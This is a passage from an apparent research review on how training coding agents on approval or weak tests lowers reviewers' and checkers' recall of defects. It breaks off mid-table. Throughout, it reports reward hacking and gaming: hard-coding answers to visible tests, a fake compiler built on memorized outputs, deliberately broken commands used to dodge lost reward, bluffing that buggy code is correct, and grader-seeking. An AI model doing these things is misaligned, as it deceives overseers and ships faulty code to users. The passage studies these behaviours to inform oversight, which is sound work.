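Other judges gave very different results on the same programs. With Qwen3-8B choosing from 16, approval exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points. With Llama-3.1-8B, approval was 11 points below accuracy under a strict prompt and 72 points above it under a lenient one. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) also reports that code judges' decisions shift with cues in the prompt when the code stays the same. A model judge's recall figure therefore applies only to the prompt that produced it, just as the human reviewers' figures in the password experiment apply only to the instructions they were given.

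Committing first helped much less with code. Requiring the judge to sketch its own algorithm before looking for faults reduced the excess of approval over accuracy from 38 points to 23 for Qwen3-8B. Requiring a complete, runnable program instead of a sketch made no real difference. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, committing first increased the excess from 59 points to 64, presumably because it was comparing the candidates with its own solutions, most of which were wrong.

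### What a reviewer could commit to before reading a diff

A reviewer can decide what the code should do before reading it. For the billing function, that might mean writing down the correct charge for a customer who changes plan on 29 February and then running the code on that date. A silent fallback to a default date would fail this test even if the code looked tidy. The reviewer can't instead write a solution and approve only an exact match, because two correct diffs for the same task can have almost no lines in common.

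Language models can write worse tests after reading incorrect code. In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had language models write tests for correct and incorrect code. On real-world code, the tests written from incorrect code were 47% worse at detecting bugs. This resembles anchoring in the mathematics judge, because a model that sees a bug may mistake it for intended behavior.

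Committing first is of little use, though, if the reviewer doesn't know what the code should do. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) compared tests written from a short ticket with tests written from a full specification. In both cases, the model writing the tests worked out the expected results without using the candidate code. In the main comparison, tests based on the ticket wrongly failed 33% of correct programs, and tests based on the specification failed none. In another test on 30 buggy programs, a model with only a plan of cases to cover caught 2 of the bugs, while one with the specification as a plain paragraph caught 27. Haeri and Ghelichi chose tasks whose tickets left out important edge cases, which favors the specification, and the specification made no difference on well-specified algorithmic problems. If nobody has written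 down how billing should treat leap years, a reviewer who commits first may make the same oversight as the agent.

The reviewer should still read the code afterward. *Spec-Driven PBT* (2026) compared property-based tests generated from the specification with those generated from the code. Such tests check a general rule on many automatically generated inputs. Of the likely bugs that only the specification-based tests found, 61% involved logic or the program's changing state, and 16% involved badly handled input. Of those that only the code-based tests found, 31% involved logic or state, and 49% involved badly handled input.

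Stricter procedures also take more of reviewers' time. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked models whether short programs met their requirements. On one benchmark, GPT-4o accepted 3.7% of buggy programs and rejected 36% of correct ones when it gave only a verdict. When it also had to explain the verdict, it accepted no buggy programs but rejected 74% of the correct ones. Asking for explanations and fixes usually led to fewer missed bugs and more false alarms, though one smaller model missed more bugs on one benchmark when it had to explain its verdicts. Comparing a diff with the reviewer's own solution could cause similar false alarms, because a valid alternative may look like a mistake.

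Even reviewers that can write and run their own tests accept many faulty patches. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Shen, Zhang and Wang gave three current Claude models 55 wrong patches to Django, a web framework. The patches had already passed a benchmark's tests, and the models accepted at least 45% of them at every effort setting. Like the test set in the worked example that had passed one round of approval, these patches had already been filtered, so recall on all of the agents' faulty patches could be higher. The labels may also be too strict, because in 32 of the 55 cases the original bug report may not require the behavior that the patch got wrong.

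The strongest of the three models often remembered the official fix from its training data. When it relied on this memory in a review, it accepted 71% of wrong patches, compared with 46% in the other reviews. Shen and colleagues caution that harder patches could explain the difference. Still, remembering the fix doesn't help a reviewer much if it isn't made to check the patch against that fix.

### Where the effect was small or absent

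Zhou chose a rigid answer format for the mathematics experiment to get low accuracy on easy problems, because the gap between approval and accuracy can't be larger than the share of answers that are wrong. When the model could reason first, it got 84% right before training, and approval exceeded accuracy by only 9 points after training. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, the model was already 89% accurate, and approval stayed slightly below accuracy.

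A small gap doesn't imply high recall, however. In the run with 84% accuracy, the judge still missed 54% of the wrong answers after training. The gap was small because few answers were wrong.

Training on the judge's approval didn't always cause inflation either. Zhou repeated the mathematics experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as author and judge. The judge's miss rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82% in three runs, but didn't rise in the other two. The training setup was the same each time, so chance seems to have decided whether the model found answers that the judge would wrongly accept. The matching procedure again kept the miss rate below 1% in these runs, but the comparison was uneven because the model solving the problems independently could write up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge had only 256.

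All the policies were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the training runs were short. The effect is in the same direction as in the student experiment, but a 26-point rise in the miss rate on grade-school mathematics is not a sound basis for predicting the size of the change for a current coding agent.

### Stronger authors make errors that are harder to reject

Recall can also fall because the agent gets better at its job. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems and judge one another's solutions. As in the student experiment, they compared wrong answers only on shared problems, specifically those that every model got wrong at least once. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

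Weaker models more often made obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves, getting simple arithmetic wrong or never giving a final answer. In one problem, two people each pick one of the first six prime numbers, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. Llama-3.1-8B first wrote that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, then counted those cases as even and concluded that the probability was 1. The judge caught the contradiction and worked out the right answer, 13/18. GPT-4o left out the case where both people pick 2, but its reasoning was otherwise consistent and led to 25/36. The same judge approved this answer, although it had solved the problem correctly when checking the weaker model's work.

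This looks like anchoring, even though the models weren't trained against the judge. When Zhou and colleagues told the judge to solve each problem first and use its own solution as a reference, stronger models' errors were still harder to reject. This prompt left the final verdict to the judge, unlike the matching procedure in the self-judging experiment.

Ability and optimization are therefore separate reasons for recall to fall. In the self-judging experiment, accuracy stayed near 20%, so better problem-solving can't explain the rise in misses. In the comparison of 15 models, the models that wrote the code hadn't been trained against these judges. Developers usually tune such models on human or model ratings, though, which may have taught the stronger ones to sound more convincing. But how convincing a program looks doesn't affect whether it passes tests, and a far larger share of GPT-4o's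 wrong programs than of a weak model's still passed the HumanEval tests.

The two effects also differ in how many defective diffs reviewers approve. Suppose an old agent gets 50% of its diffs wrong and reviewers miss 32% of those, while a new one gets 5% wrong and reviewers miss 83%. Out of 100 diffs, reviewers approve 16 defective ones from the old agent and about 4 from the new one, so the upgrade is worthwhile despite the much lower recall. If approval training instead raises the old agent's miss rate from 32% to 83% without improving its accuracy, reviewers approve about 42 defective diffs.

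A new version of a vendor's agent usually brings both effects at once. The vendor could separate them by training a second copy from the same starting model on an oracle reward and comparing the two copies' miss rates. The team can't run that comparison, so it can measure only the combined effect.

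## Fixed checkers: misses that grew in training and misses that did not

With Gemma as the judge, the miss rate rose in three training runs but not in two others with the same setup. It is hard to tell why when the judge is a language model. Simpler checkers, such as answer checkers and test suites, are easier to study because they apply the same rules throughout training. If the miss rate of one of these checkers changes, the policy's output must have changed.

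Two 2026 experiments trained models against fixed checkers, and their results seem to conflict. In one, the miss rate rose to nearly 100% by about the 50th training step. In the other, wrong programs kept passing weak tests for hundreds of steps but never came to dominate the model's output.

### Random and systematic errors

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A computer can check these answers exactly, so the researchers started with a perfect checker and added errors they had designed. At each step, each model wrote four answers to each of 64 new sums, and the training algorithm reinforced the answers that scored above the average for their sum.

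Some of the faulty checkers approved a random 20% or 50% of wrong answers. If a checker approves every correct answer and a random half of the wrong ones, a correct answer earns 1 and any wrong answer earns 0.5 on average. The model still learns to be correct, but more slowly, because the difference in reward is half as large as with a perfect checker. All wrong answers earn the same on average, so V in the selection formula is zero and the miss rate stays at 50%.

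Other checkers made systematic errors. One approved any answer close enough to the right one, and others approved any answer that contained a certain word. The table gives each model's accuracy on 500 new sums after training.

| Errors in the training checker | OLMo3-7B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 16.2% | 20.6% |
| None | 93.5% | 85.6% |
| Approves a random 50% of wrong answers | 87.4% | 82.2% |
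| Approves wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 54.3% | 69.2% |
| Approves any answer containing "Certainly" | 54.3% | 64.3% |
| Approves any answer containing "python" | 2.0% | 0.6% |

Random checker errors lower a model's score by a few points, far less than systematic errors do. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of faulty checkers and find broadly the same pattern, though tolerance for random errors varies between models. In one of the studies, a Qwen model reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark when the checker reversed its verdicts on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% without errors, while a Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed.

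### Plateau and collapse

With the checker that accepted near misses, the miss rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, so recall fell to almost 0. Learning then stalled, because the algorithm learns from differences in the checker's verdicts on the four answers to a sum, and there are none when all four pass. Accuracy levelled off well below the level reached with the perfect checker, which Egashira and colleagues call a plateau.

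Accuracy had still more than tripled, from about 16% to 54% for OLMo. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen a successful training run, even though the checker had lost nearly all its ability to catch the remaining errors. In the worked example, recall also fell as the output got cleaner.

The two trigger words had very different effects. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start of the answer and then mostly reasoned correctly, which also led to a plateau. Models rewarded for "python" wrote what looked like Python code and an invented output instead of doing the arithmetic, so their accuracy fell to almost zero. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, one gave −33.054.

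### A low initial miss rate gave no protection

The checker's miss rate at the start of training, which corresponds to a team's baseline figure, poorly predicted the outcome. Egashira and colleagues took the checker that accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one and made it accept errors in only one direction. The stricter checker began with a lower miss rate, but its miss rate also rose to nearly 1, and the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. Accepting errors in only one direction apparently taught the models to overestimate or underestimate.

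They also trained about 60 models with different three-token phrases as the trigger. The phrase "to the result" appeared in 12.1% of the untrained model's answers and "reason step by" in 12.8%, so the two checkers had similar chances to err at the start. Accuracy ended at 68% with the first phrase and 2% with the second. Before training, answers containing "to the result" were correct more often than average, so rewarding the phrase also rewarded some sound arithmetic. "Reason step by" came from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering.

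A rarer phrase, "let me verify", correlated with wrong answers about as strongly as "reason step by" did. It appeared in 5.9% of answers, and training eliminated it before the model could exploit it. Accuracy reached 89%. An error's initial frequency therefore matters, but only in combination with what else the model does when it makes that error.

The result also depends on the model being trained. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so the checker that ruined the other two models did it no harm. A checker's recall alone therefore can't predict whether its faults will harm a particular model.

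As a remedy, the researchers used the perfect checker for some of the training steps. Using it in one step out of ten was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing the "python" collapse required it in every second step. In most cases, though, the model kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, so the faulty checker's miss rate still rose to 1. Similarly, an occasional thorough audit could keep an agent's code mostly correct without preserving the recall of its everyday reviewers.

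### Weak tests on 250 programming tasks

Egashira and colleagues planted their errors, while Zhang, in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors already present in the tests of MBPP, a widely used collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, has about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, twice on the same 250 tasks, once with a reward for passing the original tests and once with a reward for passing the larger set. Each version was trained for 400 steps with five random seeds. Zhang repeated the experiment with a DeepSeek and a Llama model of similar size.

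Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main comparisons and the thresholds for judging them before seeing the results. This matters for a finding of little or no effect, because a researcher who chooses the threshold afterwards can make almost any difference look small.

The original tests kept rewarding wrong programs. Of the programs that passed them, 14.5% failed the larger test set in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference well within random variation. On 292 tasks not used in training, models trained with the larger set did only 0.2 percentage points better than models trained with the original tests. The 90% confidence interval was −0.4 to 0.7, and Zhang had set 1.5 points as the largest gap that would count as harmless.

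Zhang then audited all 2,821 approved programs in the main family that had failed the larger tests, and judged that 47.6% of them had real bugs. The 95% interval is wide (36% to 60%) because the cases cluster on a few tasks. The share was 45% for the DeepSeek model and 63% for Llama, whose cases had the least thorough audit. Errors in the larger suite caused many of the other failures. For example, one task is to find the length of the longest run of capital letters, but the reference solution has a bug, so the tests accept only 0 for "Aaa" when the right answer is 1. A team that treated the larger suite as ground truth would have counted about twice as many missed bugs as there were.

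The finding of little harm is limited because a faulty reward had much less learning to spoil on MBPP than in arithmetic. With either reward, the main model improved by less than 3 points on unseen MBPP tasks, whereas the perfect arithmetic checker raised accuracy from about 20% to about 90%.

### Why the two results conflict less than they seem to

Egashira and colleagues tracked the miss rate. Zhang tracked the share of approved programs that were wrong. Like the Mozilla figure, that share isn't a miss rate, and it can stay flat while the miss rate rises to 100%.

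Suppose a test suite approves 60 out of 100 programs, and 9 of the 60 are wrong. The 40 it rejects are all wrong too, so it misses 9 of 49 wrong programs, a miss rate of 18%. Now suppose training replaces the rejected programs with ones like those approved, 15% of which are wrong. The suite approves all 100, and 15 of them are wrong. The wrong share of approved programs is still 15%, but the miss rate has risen to 100%.

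This is what the selection formula predicts for any checker with fixed verdicts. A wrong program that passes gets the same reward as a correct one, so selection multiplies both by the same factor and their ratio doesn't change. Zhang's flat line is therefore evidence that training didn't favour wrong programs over correct ones, but it doesn't establish that recall stayed as high.

Other figures in the study suggest that recall didn't collapse either. Zhang's pass rates imply that, averaged over the whole run, the original tests approved about 21% of the main model's programs that failed at least one of the two suites, and about 13% for each of the other two models. The true miss rates were probably lower, since many of those programs had no real bug. They may have risen slightly during training, because correct programs became more common while the share of approved programs that were wrong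 stayed about the same. But the averages are too low for the miss rates to have risen to nearly 100% in the first 50 steps.

### Selected errors and invented ones

Zhang concludes that training selected errors the models already made rather than teaching them new ones. The strongest evidence comes from the three starting models, which had no reinforcement learning on these tasks. On 11 tasks where the original tests persistently approved wrong programs, Zhang sampled new programs from these models and kept those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. On 9 of the 11 tasks, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among these programs as among the trained models' wrong programs that the original tests approved.

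The wrong programs also didn't converge on a trick. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs differed from one another. A search for signs of deliberate exploitation found none in any of the three families, and the wrong programs looked like genuine attempts that had failed.

In 12% to 14% of the cases where at least one of a model's eight programs for a task passed, every passing program was wrong, so the reward could only reinforce a bug. These cases didn't become more common during training. Zhang also ran the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps with three new seeds each, and again found no growth. The evidence is good for DeepSeek but weak for Llama, where the test would more likely than not have missed a four-point rise during the run.

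The exact wording of this conclusion matters for a team that relies on a baseline, because selection among existing errors can lower recall by itself. The worked example assumed only that kind of selection, and recall still fell from 74% to 35% in one round. If Zhang is right, the models found no new way to beat the tests, but that alone wouldn't have kept the miss rate down. It stayed down because the policy changed so little.

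### One trick for every task, or a different bug for each

The errors also differed in how easy they were to learn. Writing "Certainly" works on every sum, so a model that learns to do it on one question can reuse it on the next. But a program that passes three weak tests for finding the longest run of capital letters doesn't help with a task about balanced brackets, so a model would have had to learn a separate wrong program for each task to exploit MBPP's gaps.

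*The Verification Horizon*, a 2026 paper on rewards for coding agents, draws a related distinction between wrong solutions that pass because the tests are incomplete and cases where the agent actively exploits a leak, such as by finding the official fix online. An active exploit is more likely to work across many tasks.

Some tricks are general but hard to carry out. When Egashira and colleagues had the checker approve any answer whose length fell in a certain range, the miss rate mostly stayed below 30%, apparently because the models couldn't control their answers' length well. It rose to around 50% for wider ranges, which were easier to hit.

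Weak tests can also allow a trick that works across many problems. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 training runs on LeetCode programming problems with deliberate loopholes. In one group of runs, the prompt showed a few example tests, and a program could earn the full reward just by passing them. Early on, most programs that passed only these examples were ordinary failed attempts, and few contained hard-coded answers. But hard-coding works wherever the tests are visible, and it eventually dominated. One such program, for a problem about colouring a grid, returned a stored answer for each of three grid sizes and 0 for every other size.

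Deng and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that exploitation can grow during training, and their results also show why an early audit may miss it. They measured when at least half of a model's outputs first exploited a loophole. Models with a higher initial exploitation rate didn't reliably reach that point sooner, and repeated runs with the same settings reached it at different times.

### Whether correct solutions were within reach

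A trick spreads faster if the honest alternative is seldom rewarded. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested this with models that had to judge whether a Python function was correct. The answer "correct" always earned a fixed reward without being checked, so a model could bluff by calling a buggy function correct. The answer "buggy" earned a larger reward, but only if the model supplied an input that made the function fail.

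Their basic rule multiplies the larger reward by the model's success rate at finding such inputs. If the result exceeds the fixed reward, training should keep the model honest. Otherwise, the model should learn to bluff. Suppose a bluff earns 1 and a successful bug report earns 1.5. A model that succeeds half the time averages 0.75 from honest attempts, which is less than it would get by bluffing. At an 80% success rate, it averages 1.2, so honest attempts earn more.

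In their main experiments, which used logic puzzles in place of code, no run above this threshold ended in bluffing. Runs slightly below it could recover if the model improved at the honest task quickly enough. When an honest attempt was worth 95% as much as a bluff, all four runs with a real checker slid towards bluffing and then recovered. Four comparison runs rewarded honest attempts at random, at the same average rate, and all ended in bluffing because improving at the task did not increase the reward. The two code models also fit the rule, but each setting had only one run.

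A test suite usually gives the same reward to a correct program and a wrong one that passes. When the rewards are equal, the rule favours whichever approach succeeds more reliably. Hard-coding the answers to visible tests succeeds nearly every time, so on difficult problems it has an advantage over trying to solve the problem. Zhang's models had no alternative that reliable, and about half of the main model's programs were correct.

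Other training runs show a similar pattern. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models began cheating at about the time their real performance levelled off or fell, although the cheating may have contributed to that change as well as resulted from it. Deng and colleagues found that putting easy problems first often made exploitation start earlier, perhaps because correct solutions became scarce once only hard problems were left. But having correct solutions within reach doesn't always prevent the problem. Before training, the arithmetic models could solve most of the sums within 16 attempts, yet systematic errors still came to dominate.

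### Model size and length of training

Model size alone doesn't explain the difference between the two experiments, though larger models might be better at finding exploits. Zhang's models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Egashira and colleagues saw the same plateaus and collapses in models with 1.7, 7 and 32 billion, and Deng and colleagues saw exploitation take over in models with 0.6 and 4 billion.

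The effect of longer training also varies. The arithmetic models needed about 50 steps to exploit near misses, while Zhang's DeepSeek model showed no growth in 800 steps. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) likewise reports that doubling the training on easier coding tasks left the exploitation rate about the same.

Gupta and Joshi describe other runs in which the delay was long or the outcome varied. In one study, researchers gave a judge eight artificial biases. Models took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit six of them and never exploited the other two. In another, 5 out of 10 runs that differed only in their random seed collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers, which the judge approved. When a weak judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria, the share of newly awarded credits that were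 wrong grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a stronger judge.

A flat miss rate over the first few hundred steps is therefore only mildly reassuring, since the policy may not have produced the trick yet. It is more reassuring if the errors are specific to each task and correct solutions are common. None of this evidence comes from agents working in a large code base, where results on visible and hidden tests can differ far more. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of that kind, and of the 46 studies they cover that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

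### Auditing a checker before training

A developer can look for a checker's weak points before training against it. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs for each task and counted how many of those that passed the original tests failed a larger test suite. This count predicted fairly well which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80 in the main family. On the 77 tasks it flagged, 46% of the programs approved during training failed the larger suite, compared with 2% on the other tasks. Errors were so concentrated that fixing the tests for 18 tasks would have removed about half of them, though some of those fixes belonged in the larger suite.

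The alternative is to write wrong answers on purpose. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) built deliberately faulty checkers for mathematics, code and structured commands, and fed them wrong answers of known types. The code checker approved 56% of the wrong programs. When Ray repaired it in steps, its miss rate fell from 55% to 26% after it stopped accepting programs that merely printed the expected text, and to zero after Ray added hidden tests. The zero applies only to the kinds of error Ray had thought of, and the study trained no language model. An existing open-source mathematics checker did better than Ray's faulty one but still approved 10 of 60 answers that Ray counted as wrong.

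Sampling from the model finds errors nobody would think to write, but it tends to miss rare ones. An audit of Zhang's size covers 4,000 programs, so a trick that the untrained model uses once in 10,000 programs has only about a one-in-three chance of appearing in it. Deliberately wrong answers can include such a trick if somebody thinks of it. In Zhang's experiment, the programs written during training later exposed gaps in the tests for 74 tasks where the audit had found none. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring a checker's error rates on the policy's own outputs at both the start and end of training.

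A team could audit its human reviewers in much the same way. Reviewers would read a sample of the agent's diffs under ordinary working conditions, and the team would then test the approved ones much more thoroughly than usual. This would take far more work than running a test suite, but even a small audit might show which kinds of defect reviewers keep missing.

### From a fixed checker to a human reviewer

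A test suite gives the same verdict on the same program every time, but a reviewer may approve a diff one day and reject it another. An inconsistent checker can be harder to exploit than a consistently wrong one. When Egashira and colleagues had their checker approve answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, accuracy no longer collapsed, though learning was much slower. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the word, and training went almost normally.

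This protection is weaker when a model can't solve the task. The arithmetic models could learn to do the sums, and correct answers always passed, so a trick that worked half the time was the worse option. For an agent that can't solve its task, a trick that works half the time is better than never passing. As the worked example showed, catching a hard defect now and then doesn't keep recall from falling.

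An agent trained on the verdicts of many reviewers has less to gain from any one reviewer's habits. A defect that only one reviewer in five misses earns about as much reward as one that every reviewer misses a fifth of the time. Using many reviewers does not protect against habits that nearly all of them share, such as overlooking a logged password when nobody has mentioned security.

Reviewers also notice patterns, so they would soon become suspicious if every diff returned stored answers for the same three inputs, even if the code kept passing the test suite. An agent that learned to hard-code visible tests could therefore drive the suite's recall towards zero while its defects became easier for people to catch. In the student experiment, however, training on easy tests made defects harder for people to catch.

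People can often spot the errors that a policy can learn most quickly, because those errors are repetitive. One-off bugs like those in Zhang's study are hard for people to spot, but they are also hard for a policy to learn. The silent fallback to a default date is more dangerous than either because an agent can reuse it in almost any function that handles dates, and it looks like ordinary defensive programming each time.

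## Maintainers and other reviewers reading real agent diffs

A published recall figure is an upper bound for a commercial coding agent's code if the developer rewarded the agent for winning approval from reviewers or from anything else that misses the same defects. A few developers have described their rewards in enough detail to check this.

### What developers reward

Tests are the usual training reward for tasks such as fixing a reported bug, because a developer can easily run them on a huge number of attempts. *The Verification Horizon*, a paper by the team behind the Qwen models, reports that 29% of one agent's attempts, averaged over three benchmarks, passed the tests with the help of a suspicious shortcut, such as looking up the original fix. When the team penalized these shortcuts during training, that share fell below 1%, and the share that passed without a shortcut rose from 40%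 to 61%. A copied fix is usually correct, so this kind of cheating inflates test scores but gives reviewers few hidden bugs to miss.

The Qwen team also trains on something closer to approval. It collected conversations between its senior engineers and a coding assistant, and a second model labelled each of the engineers' replies. After the opening request, 20% of replies were negative, 3.5% were positive and 77% were neutral. The most successful training method pushes the model away from responses that drew a complaint and towards the few that drew praise, and has it imitate the rest. An engineer who overlooks a bug will often just go on to the next request, so the model learns to imitate that bug. If the engineer notices the bug and complains, the model becomes less likely to repeat it. This weak approval reward, from people much like reviewers, also improved the model's score on SWE-bench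 Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes graded by tests. It scored 59.8%, compared with 54.2% for plain imitation of all the conversations.

The code editor Cursor rewards acceptance more directly. Its Tab model suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and the programmer can accept it with a keypress. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives example rewards of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for making no suggestion. The reward doesn't depend on whether the code is correct. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, or p − 0.25, so the model should make one only when p is above 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before for the same amount of typing, and nearly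 all of the reduction came from suggestions they would have rejected. The selection formula predicts the same pattern for any policy that drops what fails and keeps what passes.

Tab's suggestions are short, but Cursor applies a similar method to its coding agent, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company turns users' responses into rewards and can release a retrained version every five hours, after checking it on benchmarks. In one comparison, the agent's edits stayed in the code base 2.28% more often than before, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The feedback usually arrives within an hour, so the agent would receive the full reward for a billing function that fails only on 29 February, because nobody would have noticed the error yet.

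Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to cheat than a benchmark, because they want the work done and complain when it isn't. This argument is persuasive for failures that users can see. They describe finding and fixing two exploits. Composer learned to issue deliberately broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training process discarded those examples. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The team noticed the second exploit by monitoring how often the agent edited code. A bug that users overlook would raise the share of edits they keep, which would look like progress under the same kind of monitoring. The training does create pressure towards approval, but its effect on recall is unknown because neither of the Cursor articles measures how many accepted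 edits were wrong.

### Learning what a grader wants

An agent trained on tests might still adapt to human reviewers if it learned in training to work out what any grader rewards and produce that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and measures it by changing what a model believes about its grader.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) trains two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. The texts for one copy describe graders who reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and users who prefer ordinary loops. The texts for the other copy describe the reverse. Both copies then do the same coding tasks. If the first copy chose comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the "grader gap" would be 50 percentage points. The paper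 makes graders and users disagree because a model that believed only that graders like comprehensions might write them on the assumption that users like them too.

The researchers applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capability, with no safety training. The grader gap trended upward over the run, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and the developer, stayed comparatively flat and near zero. The late version's honesty also depended much more on its beliefs about the grader. One test of this required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then made breaking that promise the only way to finish the task. To check the method, the researchers measured a model that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained to exploit its rewards. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified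 model.

The selection calculation assumed that the policy learns from a checker's verdicts. A reward-seeking agent could also adjust to a reviewer whose verdicts it had never received, for instance by reading the project's contribution guidelines. Training on tests could then also favor code that reviewers approve. But Højmark and colleagues measured coding style and honesty, not hidden bugs, and a model that predicts its grader will reward correct code has a reason to write it.

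### Four maintainers, 296 agent diffs

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran the largest study in which maintainers reviewed agent diffs they would have to merge. In the study, published in March 2026, four active maintainers of three open-source Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 diffs by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The diffs addressed issues from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed on GitHub, as they normally would, and didn't know whether a person or a model had written a diff. They either accepted each diff or requested changes and gave their main reason.

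METR mixed in 47 human-written diffs that the projects had merged years earlier or at least at some point in the past. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose diffs maintainers accepted 34% of the time scored 50%. On this adjusted scale, acceptance was still about 24 points below the models' average score on the automated tests, and without the adjustment it was 35 points below. (With only 47 human diffs, the 68% could easily be off by ten points, and METR's margins of error leave this out.)

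Some of the rejections were about style or project standards. In others, the maintainer judged that the diff didn't fix the issue or that it broke other code. For the main comparison, METR sent maintainers only agent diffs that had passed the tests, so if these judgments were right, the maintainers caught functional defects that the tests had missed.

Recall can't be calculated from any of this, because nobody knows which accepted diffs were defective. Suppose maintainers accept 40 of 100 diffs and reject the other 60, 25 of those for a real functional fault. If 5 of the accepted diffs are also faulty, the maintainers caught 25 of 30 faulty diffs, and their recall is 83%. If 20 are faulty, they caught 25 of 45, and it is 56%.

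The 47 human diffs can't be used to measure recall, since they show how often maintainers reject work that was presumably good. That would take a second control group of diffs with known defects. METR has something close to this on a small scale. Maintainers also reviewed 31 agent diffs that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and disagreed with the tests on only one issue. METR counts that one as a test error. If the tests were right, maintainers rejected the faulty work on 26 of 27 issues. But METR didn't choose these diffs at random, and defects that a test suite catches may also be easier for people to see. Also, maintainers who reject a third of merged human work will reject many faulty diffs for reasons unrelated to the fault.

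Conditions were also better than in everyday review in some ways. The human fixes changed only about 17 lines on average, and METR paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if peers rated their reviews highly. But the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, and METR had told them that the diffs passed a test-based grader, which may have made them less suspicious.

The study weakly suggests that these agents were trained mainly on tests. Maintainers' acceptance rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, and it should have kept pace if training had strongly favored their approval. But the difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance and mostly disappears when METR counts only the models that led the field at their release. The models are also old by now. Most of the improvement between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in code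 quality, and a newer agent might draw even fewer objections. That could be because its code is better or because its faults are harder to see, and we can't tell which from acceptance rates alone.

### Programs too long to read

A maintainer can read a 17-line fix in full. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 30 much larger jobs, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. Hidden tests combine the features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test uses all three in one query. A reference program passes both sets of tests, so the job is possible.

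The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whatever the model. They did worse on the hidden tests, and the gap grew with the size of the job. Among the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The gap never exceeded 21 points on jobs under 10,000 lines, but it reached 100 on jobs over 25,000 lines, meaning that a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. Length predicts the gap only roughly (R² = 0.21). Giving the agents more rounds of revision didn't reliably close the gap.

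Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference a "reward hacking gap", which is probably too strong. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if many of them couldn't make the parts work together. But some runs clearly cheated, including one that produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorized answers to the visible tests.

Of the two kinds of failure, the fake compiler would be easier to spot in review, because anyone who opened it would see a giant table of stored answers. Features that work separately but fail together have no single wrong line to point at, and reviewers at Chromium OS were more likely to miss flaws that required understanding a large part of the program. SpecBench had no human reviewers, so it doesn't measure how much recall falls as diffs get larger. But it suggests that a recall figure from short diffs is a poor guide for an agent that writes whole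 subsystems, where a larger share of the faults probably lies between components.

### How much review agent diffs receive

Recall describes what reviewers catch in the diffs they read. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) counted how often people visibly took part in reviewing agents' pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. It also compared agent and human pull requests in the projects that had both.

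| | Agent diffs, all projects | Agent diffs, projects with both | Human diffs, projects with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of diffs | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
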